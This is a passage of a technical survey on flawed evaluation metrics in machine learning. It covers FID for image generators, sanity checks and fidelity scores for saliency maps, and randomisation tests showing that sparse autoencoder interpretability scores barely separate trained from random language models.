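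The distances computed with the two ImageNet classifiers show most of the supposed improvement, and CLIP's distance shows very little. Insensitivity is unlikely to explain CLIP's result, because its distance fell by about 40% in another comparison where the images did look better. In the first section's score model, the mix of ImageNet classes is a confounder C with a large weight b. The experiment is persuasive because it changes C while leaving image quality almost the same.

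The same thing can happen by accident. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. In another GAN, Projected FastGAN, the second network includes an ImageNet classifier, which may teach the generator to reproduce ImageNet's classes. Sauer and colleagues, who invented Projected FastGAN, had already found that people rated its faces below StyleGAN2's for quality and diversity, despite its excellent FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues later compared versions of the two with similar FIDs and found far more distorted faces from Projected FastGAN. The CLIP-based distance also favoured StyleGAN2. For this comparison, the researchers inspected the images themselves and collected no new human ratings.

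### Human ratings of 41 generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected human ratings on a much larger scale. They generated images with 41 models across four datasets: small pictures of objects (CIFAR10), ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. In each trial, a participant saw one image, either generated or from the training data, and judged whether it was real. They measured realism by the human error rate, which is the share of images that participants misjudged.

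Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, had the highest human error rates on three of the datasets and matched GANs on faces, but GANs often had better FIDs. Except on CIFAR10, none of the common metrics based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate.

FID also measures diversity, which the participants did not judge, but this explains only some of the disagreement between FID and their judgements. Stein and colleagues measured the variety of images within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, for example, was much less diverse than most of the diffusion models but still got a better FID than many of them, so diversity cannot explain the disagreement there. Diversity does explain what happened when the researchers ran a diffusion model at a setting that makes images more convincing but more alike. The model's error rate improved while its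 FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24, because a metric that covers diversity should penalise that setting.

Range restriction may also have weakened FID's agreement with the ratings. Each dataset had only 8 to 13 models, many chosen because they led the FID rankings, and Stein and colleagues ran nearly all of them at the settings with the best FID. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same formula agreed much better with the same ratings when they replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection. Changing the distance formula while keeping the network hardly affected the rankings.

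### Bell curves and sample sizes

FID's formula also assumes that the Inception features follow a Gaussian distribution. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) applied three statistical tests to the features of 30,000 photographs, and all three rejected this assumption. This is unsurprising, since features that separate 1,000 classes should form clusters. FID compares only means and covariances, so it can miss any other difference between two sets of images, as with the generator that produced only 3s and 7s.

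Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, exploited this weakness by adjusting 512 images of random noise until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. The photographs' score was inflated because 512 images are too few to estimate a covariance in 2,048 dimensions accurately. However, the artificial set still scored better when Chen used 2,500 examples per set and constructed the artificial set's features directly, with an FID of 0.003 against 19.5 for the real set.

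No ordinary generator matches the mean and covariance this exactly while producing noise, so the choice of features probably matters more in practice. A human evaluation by Jayasumana and colleagues supports this. They compared Muse, a model that turns text into images through repeated refinement, with a version whose refinement was stopped early. Raters preferred the full model's image for 92.5% of 1,633 prompts, yet the full model had the worse FID, 21.40 against 18.42. It also had the worse Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses Inception features without assuming a Gaussian. The raters' prompts differed from those used to compute the scores, but such a lopsided preference is unlikely to depend on the prompts.

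Jayasumana and colleagues also ran a subtler positive control than blur. Muse builds each image from a grid of codes, and they gave each code a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one. The images became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. Their proposed alternative, CMMD, rose from 0.721 to 1.190, correctly indicating worse images. CMMD uses CLIP features and compares the average similarity of images within each set with the average similarity between the sets, without assuming that the features follow any particular distribution.

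FID also needs many images, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries. Two samples of real images should score 0, but Chen measured 24.3 with 2,000 CIFAR10 images in each sample and 1.99 with 25,000. This bias varies between generators, so it can change their ranking. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs a case with two artificial distributions whose true distances from a third are 1123.0 and 1114.8. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1133.7 and 1136.2, which reverses the order. The standard deviations were 0.2 and 0.5, and all 100 repetitions gave the wrong order. The true distances differ by less than 1%, so this is a risk for close comparisons, and error bars would not reveal it.

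### Training a generator to lower its FID

A more demanding test is to optimise a metric deliberately and check quality by other means. Goodhart's law suggests that the metric will eventually stop tracking quality, and the test can show how far the two diverge. For years this was impractical with FID, because a training step uses about 1,000 images at most and a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, confirmed that training on single-batch estimates makes a generator worse. They solved this by keeping a running average of the feature statistics over many recent batches, while adjusting the generator only through the images in the current batch.

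Yang and colleagues also needed a scale for comparing results across feature networks. For each network, they divided the generated images' distance from the ImageNet training set by the distance of ImageNet's validation photographs, which are kept out of the training set and have an FID of 1.68 against it. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as new photographs are. The overall measure, FDr⁶, averages this ratio over six networks: Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt (a newer classifier), MAE (which learned to fill in missing parts of images) and SigLIP2 (which, like CLIP, learned from images with text).

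The table shows what happened when they gave one small generator further training with different networks.

| Networks used in further training | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
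| (Real validation photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features alone cut FID by three quarters, to less than half the figure for real photographs, but lowered the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 features made FID worse but lowered the CLIP ratio by between a third and a half, and Yang and colleagues saw better-formed objects in the images. The CLIP ratio is a fairer check than FDr⁶, which includes the networks whose features were used in training. It may favour SigLIP2, which was trained in a similar way to CLIP, but this is less of a concern for DINOv2 and MAE.

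The Inception-only images looked better than the original generator's, so optimising FID brought some real improvement, though much less than one would expect from the score. The researchers then optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher. The resulting generator had an FID of 2.09, still better than the original 3.31, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious defects. Its FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

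Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images, and collected 2,929 votes. Voters preferred the further-trained generators to the originals in all three families tested, and preferred real photographs to the best generator. FID ranked that generator above the photographs, with scores of 0.77 and 1.68, even though unseen photographs are about as clear a positive control as this field has. However, the further-trained generators shown to voters were all trained on Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE together, so the evidence against training on Inception alone comes from the other networks and the researchers' own inspection.

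### Keeping FID or replacing the network

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still defend several uses of FID. They consider a large value a reliable sign that training has failed, and they trust FID for following a training run or tuning a model's settings. They base the point about tuning on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 models. They distrust FID mainly for comparing different architectures or training methods, much as Callison-Burch and colleagues distrusted BLEU for comparing translation systems of different designs.

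FID detects severe failures. When Yang and colleagues made a 50-step generator produce its images in a single step, its FID rose from 2.59 to 291.59. But FID can mislead even when comparing versions of one model. In the Muse result, stopping early improved FID but made the images worse. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) recommends trusting the metric most when researchers carefully control the feature network, image processing, number of samples and type of comparison. Experiments within one laboratory meet those conditions more often than comparisons between published papers do.

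Some researchers now report a DINOv2 distance alongside FID, as *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) does. Stein and colleagues' ratings support that choice, but their study also found that the DINOv2 distance emphasises fidelity over diversity, so the diffusion model whose images were convincing but similar to one another still scored well.

Switching to a new network can also repeat the Projected FastGAN problem. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests an image generation method on several models, including one that works in a space built from DINOv2 features. On one dataset, the method gave that model the best DINOv2 distance, but two alternatives had better CMMD scores. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent check here because it relies on CLIP rather than DINOv2.

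Other faults have little to do with the choice of network. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that FID's behaviour depends on which real images serve as the reference, and that neither DINOv2 features nor a different distance formula removes this dependence. Instead of the Fréchet distance, some alternatives measure whether generated images are close to real ones in feature space. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) added increasing noise to 5,000 ImageNet images and found that such scores hardly changed.

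Averaging over several networks makes the score less dependent on any one of them but can hide disagreements between them. Yang and colleagues' best generator has an FDr⁶ of 1.89. Its ratio is 0.35 for MAE, which was optimised in training, and 0.57 for ConvNeXt, which was not, so by both measures its images are closer to the training set than real photographs are. Its CLIP ratio is 5.77. The low ratios partly cancel this high one in the average, although a ratio below 1 is hardly evidence that the images are better than photographs. Yang and colleagues present FDr⁶ as a more robust automatic score than FID, but not as a substitute for human evaluation. *AdvFD* (2026), a later method for training on Fréchet distances, reports both FDr⁶ and an average over only DINOv2, CLIP and ConvNeXt, which excludes all three networks that Yang and colleagues used to train their best generators.

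## Saliency maps: explanations that survive randomising the model

Human judgement, which researchers used to check BLEU and FID, failed as a metric for saliency maps. A saliency map is a picture showing how relevant each pixel of an image was to a neural network's output. People use these maps to look for faults in a network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A good map should reveal that the classifier relied on the snow. A metric for saliency maps should therefore measure fidelity, the degree to which a map reflects how the network produced its output.

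### How a program computes a map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class and x is the image. It measures how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation computes it one layer at a time, from the output back to the image. A colour pixel has three values, so the usual map shows the largest of the three gradients, ignoring signs.

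Gradient maps look noisy. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner ones by changing how gradients pass back through ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient to be positive. Suppose three ReLUs have inputs of 2, −1 and 3, and receive gradients of −0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes on −0.5, 0 and 0.4, while guided backpropagation passes on 0, 0 and 0.4. Applying this rule at every layer produces a map that looks like a crisp drawing of the object.

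Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a real network, so researchers often judged a method by whether its maps looked sensible, for example by whether a map for "bird" highlighted the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this standard is weak by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image. This blind baseline has no access to the network, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps. A viewer who knows that the network recognised a bird can easily mistake the bird's outline for the reason the network recognised it.

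### Destroying what the network learned

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when they destroy the learning. A linear model with two pixels shows what this means:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient map is (w₁, w₂). If training produced the weights (3, −1), the map marks the first pixel as more important. Replacing the weights with random values, say (−2, 4), changes the map to (−2, 4), which marks the second pixel instead. The gradient map therefore depends on the model's parameters.

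Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. For an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, the resulting map is (0, −5) before randomisation and (0, 20) after it. The sign flips, but both maps highlight only the second pixel, because a pixel with a value of zero gets zero relevance whatever the weights are. If an object is on a black background, such a map will show the object's shape regardless of what the network has learned.

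The main experiment used Inception v3, the image classifier behind FID. In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked down, replacing the weights with random numbers in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

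They compared the maps from before and after randomisation by eye and with several measures. One was the rank correlation between the pixels' relevance values, computed with and without their signs. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns within small patches, and a third compared the directions of edges.

| Method | How it makes a map | Effect of randomising the weights |
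|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score at each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel value | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Signs change, outline remains |
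| Guided backpropagation | Drops negative gradients at each ReLU | No visible change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | No visible change |

Adebayo and colleagues also found this failure in a medical imaging network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one whose weights were all random, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

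The other test trained a network on shuffled labels. The network memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but it could do no better than chance on new ones. If shuffling the diagnoses in a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. In this test, gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, so a viewer could have accepted them as explanations of a network that performed at chance on new images.

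The similarity measures did not always agree. For integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began, while the correlation of absolute values stayed high. Adebayo and colleagues counted GradCAM as a pass, although by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. As a result, later summaries differ on which methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing, whereas *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists gradient × input and integrated gradients as passes.

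### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained the result mathematically. They considered a small convolutional network with random weights, whose first layer applies many random filters to each small patch of the image. Write the patch as a vector y and the filters as w₁, w₂ and so on. A filter's ReLU is active only if wᵢ·y is positive, so the map at that patch is proportional to

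Σ vᵢwᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0

where vᵢ is the gradient arriving from the layer above. Each active filter has a part that points along y, which must be positive, and a part perpendicular to y, which is random. With the plain gradient, the vᵢ are positive or negative at random, so the whole sum is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive vᵢ. The parts along y then add up, the perpendicular parts average out, and the sum points in the direction of y. The program has redrawn the patch, and all the patches together approximately give back the original image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

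The averaging works because each filter covers few pixels. For 3×3 colour patches, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, Nie and colleagues got a worse picture from 70,000 units than from 64 convolutional filters.

Training changes which patches reach the map. First-layer filters in a trained network respond mainly to edges, so they drop smooth regions, and later layers drop more. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. To test whether this recovery depends on the network's decision, they made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda that caused the network to classify it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

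*When Explanations Lie* (2019), a later analysis of the same family of methods, traces the fault to the altered backpropagation rule. It finds that the fault cannot arise in methods that use the true gradient or treat the network as a black box. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading the maps produced by altered rules as the input information the network uses, instead of as pixel scores.

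Convolution can also produce edges without any altered rule. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout uniform regions, so their pixels all get the same gradient. Edges stand out because the pattern changes there.

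### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, in an early reply, the inventors of integrated gradients showed that their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs, which carry meaning. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the outline that remained after randomisation to the multiplication by the input. Without that multiplication, the SSIM between integrated gradients maps from before and after randomisation was almost halved. On a text classifier, both versions of the method were sensitive to the weights, so the result for images did not hold for text.

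Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background. A trained network should rely on the digit, and even a random network may respond mostly to it because the rest of the image is blank. The two networks' maps could then be similar and both correct, so we could not judge the method from their similarity.

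They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they added shapes to the digit images and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one fixed group of classes. The maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both pictures. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass by this standard.

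These experiments show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the network, which fits the theory of partial recovery, since training determines which patches get through. They don't address the panda experiment, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained for different purposes, while Nie and colleagues changed the decision of a single network. Readers also have to judge the evidence by eye again, because it consists of example maps, although here the designers knew which part of the image the network had to use.

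Binder and colleagues attacked the measurement. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If a method ignores the network and draws fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. Low similarity counts as success, so this no-skill baseline gets a nearly perfect result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration gives a sense of scale: two maps of random noise had an SSIM below 0.001. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their good results.

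The order of randomisation matters too. A cascade starts at the output, so the early layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If a pixel has no effect on those layers, it can't affect any later layer, and an accurate map should mark it as irrelevant both before and after the later layers are randomised. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for a single unit with random weights, implying that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. When they randomised one layer of a network with connections that skip over layers, the network's outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so its map should not have changed much.

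They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a method's maps, but cannot rank the methods that pass. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) and a follow-up, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), propose two variants to try to repair the test. One averages over many noisy samples. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it doesn't depend on a similarity measure or on the order in which layers are randomised. A method that produces pure noise should show no increase, because its maps are as complex before randomisation as after it.

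Most of these objections do not weaken the case against guided backpropagation on ordinary images. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so neither the order of layers nor the bias towards noise can explain the failure. Yona and Greenfeld's objection does limit the conclusion to particular tasks. The result also depends on the architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested a smoothed version of guided backpropagation on several object detectors and reports a failure on one of them. Anyone relying on a map should therefore run the test on their own network and images, because a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised cannot show what training did, whatever the reason.

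Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map of random noise would also pass. Researchers still sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the maps show what the model really sees. Other researchers have since applied the test to features found inside language models.

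### Scoring the maps

A ranking of methods needs a score for fidelity. Most such scores rest on the idea that removing an important pixel should lower the network's confidence. Pixel deletion replaces pixels one after another, starting with those the map marks as most relevant, and averages the fall in confidence:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 1 to L

where f is the probability of the predicted class, x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image after k deletions. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over three deletions, the score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 0.35. The final score is the average over many images, and higher is better. Deletion can also start with the least relevant pixels, in which case a good map should give a low score. Another measure, called faithfulness, replaces one pixel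 at a time and correlates each pixel's relevance with the resulting change in probability.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested these measures on a network that classified small photographs with 86% accuracy. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. They replaced deleted pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour, a choice that earlier papers had mostly not justified.

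The choice changed the ranking. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient × input scored best if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, scored best if they were replaced with random colours. Deleting the least relevant pixels first nearly reversed the order. The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition then scored best, even though the edge detector doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low relevance to large blocks of a single colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

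They also tested whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Krippendorff's α measures this as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The table shows α after 100 deletions for the two deletion scores, along with faithfulness.

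| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No value reaches 0.5, and most fall when the edge detector is left out, because the metrics rank it more consistently than the real methods. The average scores still had very narrow error bars because they were taken over 10,000 images, so reporting only the averages would have made the ranking look settled.

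A metric can rank saliency methods differently from image to image and still be right, because one method may really be better on frogs and another on trucks. Disagreement between metrics on the same maps is stronger evidence of a problem. The correlation between faithfulness and most-relevant-first deletion ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Even two versions of the same deletion score, differing only in the kind of replacement colour, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they present the results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, without claiming that they always are.

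Part of the problem is that deleting pixels creates images unlike any the network has seen, so its confidence may fall even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. The same doubt applies to an occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient. They covered parts of each image with a blurred copy to keep it more natural, but acknowledge that the altered images are still partly implausible.

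Remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the problem. Researchers delete the pixels that a saliency method ranks as most relevant from every training image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried useful information. To count in the method's favour, the fall has to be larger than when the same number of pixels are deleted at random. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) used this test on two methods, and accuracy fell steeply for both.

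Tomsett and colleagues left the test out because it takes a lot of compute, with a network trained from scratch for each deletion level, and because it scores a method as a whole rather than individual maps. The test also evaluates a different network from the one the maps explain. If an image contains two equally good clues and the original network used only one, a perfect map would mark that clue, but after that clue is deleted, the new network could learn the other and lose no accuracy.

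Infidelity, a newer score, is the mean squared error when the map is used to predict how the network's output will change after a random disturbance to the image. It is hard to compare between networks because the errors are in squared units of the output, so a network with small outputs can get a good score for that reason alone. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured an average infidelity of 2.84 with trained weights. Randomising the last layer lowered it to 0.06, and randomising further layers in turn raised it to more than 12 million at one stage.

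In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey find that no metric is conclusive. They describe the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend using several metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree. The saliency methods also disagree with each other. In one study the survey cites, the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey's literature search ended in April 2025, so it may have missed some recent metrics.

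Sarpong and Commey also describe a protocol for text classifiers that provides the missing ground truth. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, and confirm that the trained network uses it. They then check whether a saliency method ranks that word near the top. This positive control tests fidelity without relying on how the map looks, but a method that finds a planted word may still miss a subtler shortcut, such as the snow behind the huskies.

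## Sparse autoencoder scores: random networks that look interpretable

A saliency map explains one output at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to list the concepts that a language model represents internally. An SAE is a small neural network trained on the language model's internal activations. Two groups have adapted the randomisation test to SAEs. One gave the language model random weights, and the other fixed parts of the SAE at random values. In both cases, several standard scores hardly fell.

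### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, the activation vector x. A single number in this list often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because each concept, or feature, has its own direction in the space of activations, and there are more features than dimensions. The hypothesis also assumes that only a few features are active at once.

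An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, mostly zeros, whose entries are called latents. Its decoder multiplies each active latent zⱼ by a learned direction dⱼ and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. In the basic design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Some newer designs instead keep only the k largest latents. An SAE might have 73,728 latents for a vector of 2,304 numbers, with about 160 active on each token.

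The target quantity is how well the latents match the features that the model learned. Nobody has a list of those features, so researchers use indirect scores. Explained variance rescales the reconstruction error:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is an average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always outputting the average activation scores 0. Loss recovered measures whether the language model still predicts text well when researchers replace x with x̂. If its loss (prediction error) is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros in place of the activations and 3.35 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss.

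Neither score shows whether a latent means anything to a person, so researchers also use automated interpretability. A language model reads excerpts in which a latent is highly active and writes a short explanation. A second model uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in other text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) explains several versions of this test. In simulation, the second model predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, it judges which excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the explanation. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as an AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

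### Random weights in the language model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each model. The embeddings in the table are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

| Version | What is random | Fuzzing score, largest model | Token entropy (explained below) |
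|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All other weights, with each matrix's original mean and variance | Overlaps with trained | Low, does not rise |
| Re-randomised throughout | The same, including embeddings | Overlaps with trained | Low, does not rise |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Overlaps with trained | Low, does not rise |
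| Noise control | A fresh embedding each time a token occurs, in the trained model | Near chance | High throughout |

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write and test the explanations. The noise control shows that this model did not give every explanation a high score. Explained variance followed the same broad pattern, with the randomised versions closer to the trained model than to the control. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

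In the smallest model, however, the randomised versions had relatively low interpretability scores, and the gap between randomised and trained versions narrowed as models grew. On some measures, the step-0 version differed more from the trained model than the re-randomised versions did, perhaps because re-randomising preserves the typical size of the weights. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a model with random weights predicts text very badly whichever activations it receives, so there is hardly any loss to recover.

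One latent from a step-0 model responded to the word "trainers" in a text about tennis coaches, a report on simulation equipment and an advertisement for running shoes. A short description can predict such a latent accurately, so a random network can score well even though it has learned nothing about what the word means. The high scores for random networks may therefore be correct, much as Yona and Greenfeld argued that similar saliency maps for a trained and a random network could both be correct. Fuzzing measures how well a description predicts a latent, and it becomes uninformative when researchers use it to judge whether the SAE has found something the model learned.

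### A measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues expected random networks to produce simpler latents, so they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They added up a latent's activation on each distinct token across its top examples and divided by the total to get shares pᵢ. The token entropy is then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2.

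Entropy is useful evidence when combined with the fuzzing score. High entropy alone is not a good sign, since the noise control had it too. In the randomised versions, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have lower fuzzing scores, meaning their explanations predicted them less well. The trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens and still had high fuzzing scores, as one would expect of latents that represent abstract concepts.

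Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and do not present entropy as a direct measure of abstractness. Entropy would miss some learned features. For example, a latent that responded to "trainers" only when the word meant shoes would have to use context, but its entropy would still be 0.

### Why random networks keep the structure of text

Text is already sparse, because each position holds just one token out of tens of thousands. Write the input as x = Dz, where the columns of D are token embeddings and z is zero except for a 1 at the current token. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

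Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE can search for the columns of WD as it would for those of D. The noise control destroys this structure because a token no longer has a fixed embedding.

Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, so the equation is only a guide. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data through a small random network with a nonlinear step and found that the output still looked sparse. But the output was almost as sparse when the input was unstructured Gaussian noise, so random networks may create sparse structure as well as preserve it. They did not establish which effect matters more in transformers. The control's near-chance score suggests that sparsity without consistent tokens does not produce latents that a language model can explain.

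### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction error.

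The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen decoder keeps its directions dⱼ at random values. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, and learns only its thresholds and the decoder.

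They also used scores for sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies text, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing replaces latents for one word with those for another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2, a language model from Google.

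| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

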